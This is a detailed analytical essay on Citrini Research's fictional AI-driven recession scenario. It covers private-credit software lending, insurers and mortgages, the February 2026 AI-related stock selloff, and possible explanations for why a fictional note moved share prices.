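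The agents in Citrini's scenario also need access to every store, but some companies refused to give it. Amazon blocked outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Retailers have an incentive to offer their own assistants instead. Walmart found that customers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer, whereas Citrini expects bargain-hunting agents to lower spending. Some banks rewrote their terms to ban personal agents from customers' accounts (Barmann, 2026, *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*). Citi, PNC and Citizens made customers liable for what their agents did (Inteligencia, 2026, *AI Agent Liability*). If banks apply the same rule to card purchases, cards will lose some of their advantage over stablecoins.

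In March, OpenAI retreated from offering shopping directly, and shares in delivery and travel companies rose that day, The Information reported. In November it returned with a digital wallet that lets agents pay through American Express, Visa and Mastercard, within limits the customer sets. Stripe was a closer rival to the card companies than stablecoins were. Yang reported in *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe had taken the lead in handling agents' payments.

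## The scenario's financial crisis in private credit and mortgages

By the middle of 2027, the economy in Citrini's scenario is in recession, but the financial system still works. The crisis begins in private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds rather than banks or public bond markets. Private-equity firms have used these loans to buy software companies, assuming that sales would grow by around 15% a year indefinitely. When customers leave or demand discounts, some of the companies can't meet the terms of their loans. Life insurers turn out to hold many of the loans, and regulators force them to raise money or sell assets. By June 2028, investors have begun to doubt mortgages as well.

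### Zendesk's $5 billion loan

The note's main example is Zendesk. The private-equity firms Hellman & Friedman and Permira bought it for $10.2 billion in 2022, using $5 billion from a group of lenders led by Blackstone, according to Citrini Research. Citrini puts the debt at roughly 25 times Zendesk's yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, which implies earnings of about $200 million a year. Interest at 10%, for example, would cost $500 million a year. The lenders therefore relied on annual recurring revenue, the yearly subscription income a software company expects to keep, and on the growth of that revenue.

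In the scenario, AI agents answer customers' questions so well by September 2027 that Zendesk's clients no longer need software for managing human support staff. Zendesk breaches its covenants, the conditions a borrower must meet besides paying on time, and lenders mark its loan down to 58 cents on the dollar.

For the loan to be worth only $2.9 billion, Zendesk would have to be worth about 72% less than its buyers paid. The fall would have to be that large because the owners put up about $5.2 billion, and they lose all of it before the lenders lose anything. Citrini's narrator complains that fund managers cut their valuations slowly, from 100 to 92 to 85, while the share prices of similar companies implied 50. But if Zendesk lost half its value, it would still be worth $5.1 billion, just enough to repay the debt.

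GlobalCapital's *In the software meltdown, it's not the liquidity, stupid* makes the same argument about the whole sector. Senior lenders, whom a failing company must repay first, should eventually recover most of their money, so private-equity owners are at greater risk. However, MSCI's *Run Risk or Rational Repricing?* (2026) found that software companies carry more debt than private credit's other borrowers and depend more on future growth, so disappointing growth hurts them more.

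### How much private credit has lent to software companies

Citrini says private credit grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to over $2.5 trillion by 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Funding Risks*, a chapter of its financial stability report, gives only $1.4 trillion, but that figure covers only loans to American companies. *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, supports the larger figure. It reports that loans to subscription-software companies grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion, or 19% of direct lending, which implies a total of about $2.6 trillion.

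Citrini also quotes executives at Blackstone, KKR and Apollo as saying that software makes up 7–13% of their assets. It gives no source for this range, and most other estimates are much higher. Some of these estimates cover business development companies (BDCs), American funds that lend mainly to small and mid-sized firms and must disclose every loan. Avalos, Cornelli and Eren (2026) found in *AI disruption in private credit* that BDCs had lent about $115 billion to software companies. The rating agency KBRA classifies borrowers itself instead of relying on the managers' labels. The research firm Octus also examines what each borrower does, and its estimate is the highest (Fischer, in *Private Credit Software Exposure Hits 32% in Octus’ Q1’26 BDC Portfolio Analysis*).

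| Estimate | What it covers | Software share |
|---|---|---|
| Managers quoted in the note | Assets of Blackstone, KKR and Apollo | 7–13% |
| BIS | Direct loans, subscription software only | 19% |
| Avalos and colleagues | Loans by BDCs | 21% |
| KBRA | Private-credit debt that it assesses | 22% |
| Fischer | BDC portfolios | 32% |

The managers' range may still be accurate, because these firms also own property, infrastructure and other assets, so software is a smaller share of the total. For an investor in one of their lending funds, software's share of loans is more useful.

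Even a very bad outcome for software would leave most of private credit intact. If all $500 billion in loans defaulted and lenders recovered 58 cents on the dollar, they would lose $210 billion, or about 8% of all private credit. The losses would be uneven, though. Avalos and colleagues found that the five BDCs that lend the most to software companies hold 37% of all BDC software loans. About 60% of the lending goes to companies that borrow from seven or more BDCs, up from under 10% in 2015, so one large default would affect many funds at once.

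### Software loans during 2026

At the end of 2025, less than 1% of BDCs' software loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than for their other loans. Lenders also charged software companies no more than they charged other borrowers. Avalos and colleagues suggest that software borrowers may have been as sound as the rest, or that competition among lenders had made them careless.

BDCs wrote down 81% of their software loans in 2026, compared with 40% of other loans, according to data in KSL's *US private credit firms mark down more loans* (2026), a Reuters analysis from September. Most of the cuts were small. Across 44 BDCs, the value of all investments fell from 99.25% of their cost at the end of 2025 to 97.57% in June. Some of the larger losses came from a few companies. At Ares Capital, two software borrowers accounted for over a third of the $527 million in net unrealized losses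 in the first half of the year.

Software companies rarely defaulted, however. The rating agency Fitch put the default rate across American private credit at a record 6.3% for the year to August, but at only 0.6% for technology software, the lowest of any sector (方 (2026), in *美國私人信貸違約率攀升至6.3%創紀錄 惠譽示警風險擴大*). Fitch defines default broadly, including cases where lenders agree to give borrowers more time. It attributed software's low rate to steady subscription income and low capital needs. Its count may miss some troubled software companies because it classifies some by the industries they serve, as Reuters' *US private credit defaults hit record 9.2%* (2026) notes. For example, a company that sells software to hospitals might count as healthcare.

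The investment bank Houlihan Lokey recorded fewer defaults than Fitch, but its default rate also rose, from 0.8% of outstanding loans in the second quarter to 1.5% in the third. Covenant breaches rather than missed payments accounted for about 98% of the increase, and lenders often waive such breaches. Healthcare had the most defaults. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reports that the bank blamed healthcare companies' acquisition debt, which had grown faster than their earnings. AI had little to do with the healthcare defaults, and KBRA considered inflation, energy prices and high interest rates a greater near-term risk to private credit than AI (KBRA).

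The low default rate is good evidence that AI had not yet stopped many software companies from paying their lenders, but it is a weak guide to 2027 and 2028. Lenders can let a struggling company add interest to its debt instead of paying it in cash, which postpones a missed payment. Octus found that software companies paid an average of 12.8% of their loan interest this way, known as payment in kind, though lenders had agreed to most of it when they made the loans. Fewer than 10% of the loans come due before 2028. Executives at the fund manager Blue Owl also said refinancing could become difficult that year, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*.

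Refinancing also depends on lenders' willingness to lend to software companies, which had already weakened by October 2026. Vukelj (2026), in *Private Credit*, reported that direct lending to software companies owned by private-equity firms was declining. A company with steady sales can still default if no lender will refinance its loan. In Citrini's scenario, the first defaults occur in the third quarter of 2027, slightly before most of these loans mature, but a breached covenant like Zendesk's can cause a default before maturity.

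### Locked-up money and withdrawals

Citrini concedes that private credit should be able to survive such defaults. Banks fund long-term loans partly with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, so a rumor can force a bank to sell good loans cheaply. Most private-credit funds are closed-end: investors commit their money for seven to ten years and can't demand it back, so managers can hold a bad loan and negotiate with the borrower. BDCs also borrow much less than banks, partly because the law limits their debt.

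The exception is a newer kind of fund, sold to individuals, that lets investors withdraw some money every quarter. The Federal Reserve estimates that these funds hold about 20% of private credit's net assets. Most intend to pay out no more than 5% of their value each quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, investors in the 12 largest non-traded BDCs asked to withdraw an average of 12.1%, and seven funds paid only 5%, according to With Intelligence's *What is actually going on in BDC portfolios?* Investors withdrew $12.7 billion from non-traded BDCs in the first half of the year, according to Kelly's *After a tough year, are private credit funds and BDCs in line* (2026).

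The narrator says private credit has "no depositors to run", so the scenario barely covers investors withdrawing their money. In 2026, withdrawal requests were the greatest source of pressure on private credit, and fear of AI was one cause. At Blue Owl's technology fund, requests reached 39% of shares in the third quarter. With a 5% limit on withdrawals, a fund facing that many requests pays investors about 13 cents of each dollar they ask for. The limit prevents a sudden sale of loans but leaves investors waiting, and many ask again the next quarter. Blue Owl said repeated requests made up most of the demand at its larger fund.

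Official bodies and rating agencies mostly thought the funds could meet withdrawals. In May, the Fed called the risk from further withdrawals "limited and manageable" (Bloomberg, *Fed Sees Private Credit Redemptions as ‘Manageable’ Risks*, 2026). Fitch calculated that the non-traded BDCs it rates could pay out 5% a quarter for a year without any new investors, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Fitch says non-traded BDCs can withstand redemptions surge* (2026). Avalos and colleagues were less confident and cited research showing that cash and loan repayments usually can't cover repeated payouts of that size. A fund would then have to borrow from its banks or sell loans.

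Moody's lowered its outlook for BDCs in April, after the sector's first net outflow (Alternative Credit Investor's *Moody’s downgrades outlook for $400bn BDC sector amid redemption pressures* (2026)). But redemption requests at Blue Owl's two non-traded funds fell from $5.4 billion in the first quarter to $4.2 billion in the third. Kelly reported that by November, managers hoped requests across the industry would drop below the 5% limit in the first half of 2027.

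### Life insurers and offshore reinsurers

In the scenario, private credit's locked-up money fails for a different reason. Much of it comes from life insurers owned by the fund managers. In reality as in the scenario, Apollo bought Athene, KKR bought Global Atlantic and Brookfield bought American Equity. The insurers sell annuities, which pay an income in return for money up front, and invest that money in loans their parent companies arrange. The parent earns a fee for managing the loans and keeps the difference between what the loans earn and what the annuities cost.

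Insurers must hold capital, which is their own money, to absorb losses. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion in loans and must hold capital equal to 5% of them, or $500 million. If regulators raise the requirement to 10%, the insurer has to find another $500 million or sell half its loans. If buyers will pay only 90 cents on the dollar, selling $5 billion of loans loses $500 million, which is all the capital the insurer had. The low price may also force other insurers to mark down similar loans.

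In Citrini's scenario, regulators in New York and Iowa tighten the rules in November 2027, the month of the crash, so the collapse is partly a result of policy. Regulators who feared forced sales could phase in a new requirement over several years, but annuity customers would be less protected in the meantime if losses kept growing.

The last link is reinsurance, which is insurance that an insurer buys. An American insurer sells an annuity and passes the obligation to an affiliate in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, where the rules let it hold less capital. The affiliate raises money from outside investors and invests it in loans made by their parent company. When a loan defaults, the loss might fall on the investors or the affiliate. If neither can pay, the loss returns to the American insurer, which still owes the customer an income. Citrini's narrator says that during the crisis nobody can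 work out who bears the losses.

Official data support part of this account, but they don't show how much software debt the insurers hold. The Federal Reserve estimates that about 37% of life insurers' assets were hard to sell in 2024. That category includes private credit, risky bonds and securities backed by property loans. Insurers' less traditional borrowing, some of which lenders can decline to renew, grew 15% after inflation in 2025 to $531 billion, but it was still a small share of their assets. In May 2026 the Fed reported that debt at the largest life insurers was in the top quarter of its historical range, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

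Avalos and colleagues share Citrini's concern about hidden connections. They think trouble in software lending would probably spread through lenders that disclose less than BDCs and whose links to banks are hard to trace. GlobalCapital doubts that banks would suffer much, because they have lent little to private-credit funds.

### Prime mortgages

Mortgages matter more to the scenario's outcome than software loans because the mortgage market is much larger, at about $13 trillion. Citrini's borrowers have excellent credit scores, made 20% down payments and proved their income, whereas many people who got mortgages before the 2008 crisis could never have afforded them. The narrator says the loans in the scenario "were good on day one" and became risky only when AI reduced what the borrowers could earn.

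For example, if the former product manager who now drives for Uber had a mortgage that took 30% of her $180,000 salary, she owes $54,000 a year, more than the $45,000 she now earns. In the scenario, people like her keep up their payments for a while by draining their savings, borrowing on credit cards and cutting all optional spending, so shops and restaurants are hurt well before lenders are.

A borrower who can't make her mortgage payments may still be able to repay the loan by selling the house, so the lender doesn't necessarily lose money. Suppose she bought the house for $1 million with a loan of $800,000 and has repaid none of it. After the 11% fall that the scenario gives for San Francisco, the house is worth $890,000. If selling costs 6%, she receives about $837,000, repays the loan and keeps about $37,000. The price would have to fall by about 15% before the lender lost money, and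 owners who bought years earlier would usually have more equity. Many subprime borrowers before 2008 had made little or no down payment, so a much smaller fall in prices left them owing more than their homes were worth.

Citrini's scenario would become more dangerous if many people had to sell their homes at once. Laid-off professionals tend to live near others in the same industries, so the most likely buyers would fear for their own jobs. Prices in those areas could fall by more than 15%. The narrator mentions missed payments in districts with many jumbo loans, which are mortgages too large for the government-backed company Fannie Mae to buy. Banks hold many of these loans, so they would bear much of the loss. But in June 2028 missed payments are still well below their 2008 levels, and the narrator only fears that the mortgage market will crack later that year.

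## What fell in the February 2026 selloff

When Citrini Research published the note, investors had already spent three weeks selling shares in companies they thought AI might displace. The financial press called this the AI scare trade. It started with software and data companies, spread to insurance, real estate and trucking, and reached payment and delivery companies the day after the note came out.

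### The first three weeks

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, according to Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026). Each plugin is a set of instructions, data and scripts that prepares Claude for one kind of job, such as reviewing legal documents or building financial models. The following Tuesday, investors sold shares in companies that charge for similar work. LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, closed down 19.7%, the advertising group Omnicom 11.2% and the financial-data company FactSet 10.5%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost 20% over the week, its steepest fall ever.

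Software shares were falling before the plugins came out. The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV), an index fund, lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, The Edge Singapore reported. It dropped another 12% in the first four trading days of February.

In the second week of February, the selling moved to a different industry each day, as Reuters' *From Software to Real Estate* (2026) shows. On Monday the 9th, insurers in the S&P 500 fell 3.9% after the online platform Insurify released a tool on ChatGPT for comparing car insurance. On Tuesday the wealth-management firm Altruist introduced AI tax planning, and the brokers LPL Financial, Raymond James and Charles Schwab each lost more than 7%. The property-services companies CBRE and Jones Lang LaSalle fell about 12% on Wednesday. On Thursday Algorhythm Holdings, which used to sell karaoke machines, said its software had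 raised customers' freight volumes by 300–400% without a matching increase in staff, and the Dow Jones Transportation Average fell 4.4%.

Some companies' shares fell on news that had little to do with their business. Shares in the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson fell 15% that week, although it mostly arranges cover for businesses and Insurify's tool was for drivers. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, quoted in *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout* (Pringle, 2026), thought the selling of "old economy" companies was overdone. He found the fall in technology shares more reasonable, because prices in October had implied that almost every technology company would gain from AI.

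### The $2 trillion loss in software

J.P. Morgan estimated that software companies had lost about $2 trillion of market value by the second week of February, measured from their peak. Reuters put the peak in October and found that about half of the loss had come in the two weeks before 14 February. Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull*, mistakenly attributes the whole loss to a single week.

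Even that half was not all due to the plugins. Reuters reporters Singh and Ahmed counted about $1 trillion in market value lost between 28 January and 5 February. More than a third of that probably came from Microsoft, which lost $357 billion in one day in late January after reporting slower growth in its cloud business.

J.P. Morgan called software's 34% fall the largest in any 12 months for over 30 years, apart from recessions. Software had made up 12% of the S&P 500, so its fall of nearly 30% by 5 February would on its own have lowered the index by about 3.6%, but the index was only 2.6% below its record. *Software selloff giving you déjà vu?* (Pringle, 2026) quotes Henry Allen of Deutsche Bank, who attributed this to investors moving money into industries such as energy and consumer staples. Allen saw the same pattern in 2000, when other shares rose for months while technology fell, though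 the S&P 500 still ended that year down more than 10%.

Falling profits don't explain the loss either. Analysts expected the profits of software and services companies in the S&P 500 to grow 19% in 2026, up from 16% a few months before, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). But investors would now pay less for those profits. Salesforce had traded at an average of 46 times its expected yearly profit over the past decade, and now traded at 14 times. A share is a claim on profits for as long as the company exists, so investors who worry about profits in 2030 may sell even if 2026 looks good. It is also hard for a company to reassure them with one good quarter. The software company AppLovin reported better profits than analysts expected, and its shares fell 19.7% the next day.

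Shares in the private-equity firms featured in the note had also fallen before it came out, because investors worried about the firms' loans to software companies. By mid-February, Blackstone, KKR, Apollo, Ares, TPG and Blue Owl were each down between 13% and 24% since the start of the year.

### Monday 23 February

The S&P 500 rose briefly on the morning after the note came out, then fell for the rest of the day. The closing figures are from the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026).

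| Index | What it covers | Close | Change on the day | Change since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 500 large companies | 6,837.75 | −1.0% | −0.1% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 30 large companies | 48,804.06 | −1.7% | +1.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | Companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange | 22,627.27 | −1.1% | −2.6% |
| Russell 2000 | Smaller companies | 2,620.99 | −1.6% | +5.6% |

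The S&P 500 fell more on 12 February, the day of Algorhythm's announcement, than on the Monday after the note. It lost 1.6% on the 12th and closed at 6,832.76 (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*), slightly below its close that Monday.

Individual companies fell much further than the indexes. Vlastelica and Ford report in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* that IBM had its worst day since 2000. The table lists some of the largest falls with the news that most directly concerned each company, though that news may not have caused the fall.

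| Company | Fall at the close | News about its business |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | Anthropic's post on COBOL |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | Anthropic's security tool |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | The note |
| Cognizant | 6.6% | Anthropic's post on COBOL |
| American Express, KKR, Blackstone | at least 6% | The note |
| Accenture | 6% | Anthropic's post on COBOL |
| Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One, Apollo | at least 4% | The note |

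Banks fell about as much as software companies. *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* (Guilfoyle, 2026) reports that the KBW Bank Index fell 4.4%, JPMorgan Chase 4.2% and Citigroup 4.5%. The Dow Jones U.S. Software Index lost 3.9%. Five of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose, led by consumer staples and health care, which investors considered relatively safe from AI.

Published figures for the day differ, in some cases probably because they date from before the close, but the differences don't change the overall account of the selloff. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) puts the Dow at 48,742, 62 points below the Associated Press' closing figure, and IBM's loss at 13.4%. The largest difference is for CrowdStrike, which fell around 11% according to *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

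### The other news of the day

IBM's fall had a more specific explanation than Citrini's recession scenario. That morning, Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) described how its coding agent, Claude Code, could help replace software written in COBOL, a decades-old programming language still used in an estimated 95% of American cash-machine transactions. Few programmers still understand these systems, and working out what the code does is the most expensive part of rewriting it. Anthropic said that AI could do much of that analysis, so a team might finish in "quarters instead of years", with people still planning and checking the work.

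Much of this software runs on IBM's mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments use, so cheaper rewriting could help customers leave. IBM replied that moving the code could not reproduce decades of work integrating hardware and software, as ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization* reported. The post was a more direct threat to the consultants who do the rewriting. Accenture and Cognizant, which sell that service, lost about half as much as IBM, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026), but they also have many other businesses.

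Cybersecurity shares had been falling since the previous Friday, 20 February. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) announced Claude Code Security, a tool that searches a company's code for weaknesses and suggests fixes for a person to approve. JFrog, which helps companies manage and secure the software they release, dropped nearly 25% that Friday. CrowdStrike lost 8% on the Friday and 9.8% on the Monday, or about 17% in two trading days.

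CSIS considered this an overreaction. Anthropic's tool checks code before a company uses it, whereas CrowdStrike's products watch for attackers on running systems. A company with flawless code would still need to notice when somebody logs in with a stolen password. By this reasoning, the tool was a threat to firms that sell code scanning, such as Veracode and Snyk, but not to most of the companies whose shares fell. CSIS added that later AI systems might affect more of the industry.

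Investors also had new tariffs to consider. On the Friday, the Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2025. Trump announced a 10% tariff on imports the same day, to last up to 150 days, and raised it to 15% on the Saturday. The European Union and India responded by suspending trade talks. In *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, Choe (2026) put the tariffs first among the reasons for Monday's fall. Since investors learned of both the tariffs and the note over the weekend, the timing of the fall can't show which mattered more.

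Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, a book about rare and extreme events, also issued a warning on the Monday. He told Bloomberg that the rise in AI shares depended too heavily on a few companies and had entered a fragile phase, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. He expected larger price swings and possibly bankruptcies in the software industry, and advised investors to buy protection. Universa Investments, which sells such protection, held the Miami event where he was speaking, according to Finance News Network's *Taleb Warns of AI-Driven Market Fragility*.

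Other large falls that day had nothing to do with AI. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk lost 16.4%, more than IBM, after its new obesity drug did worse than a rival's in a trial. United Airlines lost 5.2% because a snowstorm had grounded thousands of flights in the Northeast.

### Prices after the selloff

The S&P 500 rose 0.8% on Tuesday, recovering nearly three quarters of Monday's loss (Choe, 2026, *The AI love-hate trade roars*). The chipmaker AMD gained 8.8% on a deal to supply Meta. IBM rose 2.7% but was still almost 11% below its price on the Friday before the note.

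Anthropic, which had contributed to the fall in software shares, also helped them recover. On 24 February it presented more plugins, with partners that included FactSet, Salesforce's Slack and DocuSign. IGV was up 2.4% during the day, according to *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (Cherian, Shankar and Agarwal, 2026). FactSet had lost 10.5% on 3 February, when investors saw Anthropic's plugins as competition. It gained 5.9% on 24 February because one of the new plugins would bring its data into Claude, which made the technology look like a way to reach customers. FactSet's shares were still down 30.6% for the year.

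On Wednesday the S&P 500 rose another 0.8% to 6,946.13, about 0.5% above its level before the note, according to *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday's spooked stock swoon* (Choe, 2026). Nvidia gained 1.4%, and after the close it reported better profits than analysts expected. Investors also worried that Alphabet and Amazon, which build AI, might never earn back what they were spending on Nvidia's chips and other equipment.

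The S&P 500 fell 0.9% over February as a whole, and its information-technology companies fell 4%, according to S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026). Seven of the index's eleven sectors gained, led by utilities, which rose 9.9%.

In March, the war with Iran and oil prices affected the market more than AI did. By the 24th, the S&P 500 had fallen to 6,556.37, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 3/24/2026* (2026). That was 4% below its close on the day after the note, a much larger loss than the one on 23 February.

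Software shares recovered strongly from the spring. IGV stood at $90.21 on 30 June (FinancialContent, *iShares S&P Software Index Fund*) and at $101.85 on 26 August (24/7 Wall St., *IGV Archives*). By 13 October it had risen 41% since April (Ehsan, 2026, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*). Reversing the earlier 34% fall would take a rise of 52%, so if software shares were no higher in April than in early February, a 41% rise would leave them at least 7% below their peak.

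The recovery also didn't end investors' fear of AI. On 26 August, Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax and the accounting program QuickBooks, fell 12% because investors thought AI might replace both. Adobe and ServiceNow fell 3% the same day. The fund as a whole had done well since April, but individual stocks like Intuit could still fall suddenly, as many had in February.

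## Why a fictional scenario could move share prices

In theory, share prices change when investors learn something new about companies' future profits. Citrini's note contained no new facts about any company, and Citrini had called it a scenario, not a prediction. On Noahpinion, Noah Smith doubted that the analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had ignored AI until a blogger mentioned both companies in a science-fiction story. He contrasted the note with Anthropic's announcements about COBOL and security flaws, which concerned real AI capabilities.

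In the scenario, the S&P 500 climbs to almost 8,000 by October 2026, about 16% above its level on the Friday before the note came out. Even an investor who trusted that timetable had no clear reason to sell everything at once, and would have kept an index fund until the autumn.

### Four explanations

Smith thought the selling looked like "a wave of sentiment", in which traders read the note, got scared and sold the companies that Citrini mentioned. He saw DoorDash's fall as a sign of this, because he thought better coding tools were little threat to the company.

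Alternatively, investors may have learned something from the note. One analyst may know that AI threatens software companies, and another that life insurers hold private loans, without either working out what the threat means for the insurers. Van Geelen had noticed that software, financial technology, private equity and bonds were moving in similar directions, and he built the scenario to explain why, according to *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a summary of his Odd Lots interview.

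Investors sometimes wait for someone else's analysis before acting on public facts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after usage data and outside analyses had circulated. Citrini's readers, however, had only an argument to assess rather than a real product.

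The change of mind needn't have been large. By June 2028 in the scenario, the S&P 500 is at about 4,960, which is 28% below its level just before the note. In the interview, van Geelen gave the scenario a probability of 10–15%. If investors had thought it impossible and now gave it a 10% chance, the index should have fallen by roughly

0.10 × 28% = 2.8%,

ignoring dividends, interest and any rise that investors would otherwise have expected. It actually fell 1.04%, which corresponds to an increase in probability of less than four percentage points. DoorDash's fall of 6.6% corresponds to ten points if the company would lose two thirds of its value in the scenario. An investor could therefore sell sensibly while thinking the story unlikely. But the S&P 500 was back above its earlier level by Wednesday, so either this change of mind didn't last or good news outweighed it.

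The selling may also have caused more selling. A fund manager who thinks the note is nonsense may still sell DoorDash on Monday morning to get out before other people's selling lowers the price. Millions of people had seen the note, and it included some companies' stock tickers, so traders could guess which shares others would sell. Krugman (2026), in *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*, recalled that when the economist Robert Shiller asked investors during the crash of October 1987 why they were selling, the only consistent answer was that prices were falling.

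Barry Ritholtz, a money manager and Krugman's guest in that interview, was skeptical of all such accounts. He said people can always find a rational explanation after a fall, but asked why nobody had mentioned the cause beforehand if it was so obvious. People might have blamed the note for a fall that had other causes. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* described the note as adding to uncertainty about trade and to pressure from new AI tools. The timing also leaves room for doubt, because anyone could read the note on Sunday, yet the S&P 500 rose briefly on Monday morning before it fell.

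These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Which companies fall most | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened traders sold the companies named | Those that Citrini named | Prices recover as the fear fades |
| Investors learned something | All companies with the same weakness, named or not | The fall lasts |
| Traders expected others to sell | Those that everyone expects others to sell, probably the ones named | Prices recover once the selling stops |
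| Other news caused the fall | Those most affected by the other news | It depends on that news |

### Companies that Citrini named and companies it left out

A good test would pair each company that Citrini named with a similar one that it left out, then compare their share prices before and after publication. It would exclude companies with news of their own, such as IBM, whose fall had "a little more context", according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). If the named companies fell further and soon recovered, frightened or strategic selling would be the likely cause. Prices alone wouldn't show which, so researchers would have to ask the sellers, as Shiller did.

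The pairs would be hard to choose because Citrini wrote about companies whose shares investors were already selling. Shares in the note's private-equity firms had fallen 13–24% in the weeks before publication. The selling might have continued without the note, so the two companies in each pair would need similar earlier losses as well as similar businesses. The test should also cover companies that prosper in the scenario, such as Nvidia and the turbine maker GE Vernova, because readers who acted on the story had reason to buy their shares.

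Nobody appears to have published such a test. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) contains the closest one, an event study that covers the right days but concerns Anthropic's news about COBOL. An event study estimates how a share would normally have moved and treats the difference between that and its actual move as the effect of the news. If a bank's shares usually move 0.3% for every 1% move in software shares, and software shares fall 4%, the bank's shares should fall 1.2%. If they fall 4.4% instead, their abnormal return is −3.2%.

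Gong compared 24 companies with a benchmark of seven large software and infrastructure companies. Eight of the 24, including IBM and Accenture, maintain or modernize old computer systems. The other sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that probably depend on such systems. The last column of the table is the difference between Gong's two windows.

| Average abnormal return | 23–25 February | 24–25 February | 23 February alone |
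|---|---|---|---|
| Eight IT companies | −6.4% | −0.9% | −5.5% |
| Sixteen financial companies | −2.6% | +0.3% | −2.9% |

The IT companies' fall is consistent with the COBOL news, but the financial companies' fall isn't, because cheaper modernization should save banks money. Something else probably moved the financial shares on the Monday, possibly the note or the new tariffs. The loss relative to software companies hadn't reversed by Wednesday, although two days is a short time for fear to fade.

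But financial companies also did worse than this benchmark in Gong's other periods. They lost 1.0% around an Anthropic announcement on 27 January and 3.1% around its report on the labor market on 5 March, so the 2.6% in February was not unusual. The benchmark includes ServiceNow and Salesforce, which both appear in the note. If the note pushed those two down, other companies' abnormal losses would look too small. Gong calls the exercise exploratory and reports averages for the whole financial group, which mixes American Express and Capital One with companies that Citrini didn't single out.

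Even a better-designed study could misjudge the note's effect on share prices. In *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) show that the usual method gives wrong answers when its model of normal returns is wrong, and they consider it almost certain that the model is wrong. The errors are worst in volatile periods and when an event's timing depends on market conditions. February 2026 was volatile, and van Geelen wrote the note in response to what the market was doing.

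Averaging over many events helps, but it only works for events that recur. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of AI models and found that the shares most sensitive to AI did better than the least sensitive ones in the days around each release, so prices do seem to respond to real news about AI. One of those releases, a new version of Google's Gemini, came out on 19 February, two trading days before the Monday selloff, and is another possible cause of it.

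American Express, which suffers most of the card companies in the scenario, fell at least 6% on the Monday. JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, which Citrini doesn't discuss in its passage on payments, fell 4.2% and 4.5%. On this rough comparison of closing prices, American Express lost at least 1.5 percentage points more than either bank, but most of a 6% fall would have been common to all three. The available figures for Visa, Mastercard and Capital One, "at least 4%", are too vague to show whether they did worse than the banks.

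The banks' losses fit a real change of mind among traders, because large banks also issue credit cards and employ and lend to office workers. The losses fit a general fall caused by tariffs just as well, but they don't fit traders simply having sold the companies on a list.

The pattern was similar among software companies. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in GoLocalProv's *U.S.: Dow Plummets, It May Have Been Caused By One AI Warning*, listed ServiceNow among the named companies that fell sharply. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, gave Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler as examples of falling "stocks named in the report". Each lost more than 9%, but Citrini mentions none of them in its account of the software industry. CrowdStrike and Zscaler sell security software and were already under pressure from Anthropic's new tool. Datadog mainly sells software for monitoring computer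 systems, and it lost more than twice as much as the software index.

On this evidence, the note probably worsened the losses of some companies it named, particularly American Express and DoorDash, which had little other news to explain such large falls. The evidence for a lasting reassessment of the whole market is weak, and finance experts weren't convinced that one was due. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* asked a panel whether an AI productivity boom over the next five years would substantially lower the share prices of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. One panelist, Anil Kashyap, thought Citrini's scenario had large organizations changing far faster than is plausible.

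### How stories spread among investors

Shiller's later book, *Narrative Economics* (2019), compares the spread of stories to the spread of disease. A story keeps spreading as long as each person who hears it passes it on to more than one other person on average. Stories about particular people tend to spread better than abstract arguments, and famous people help spread them. Citrini's product manager who ends up driving for Uber is easier to remember than a falling labor share, and Michael Burry's post introduced the note to many more readers.

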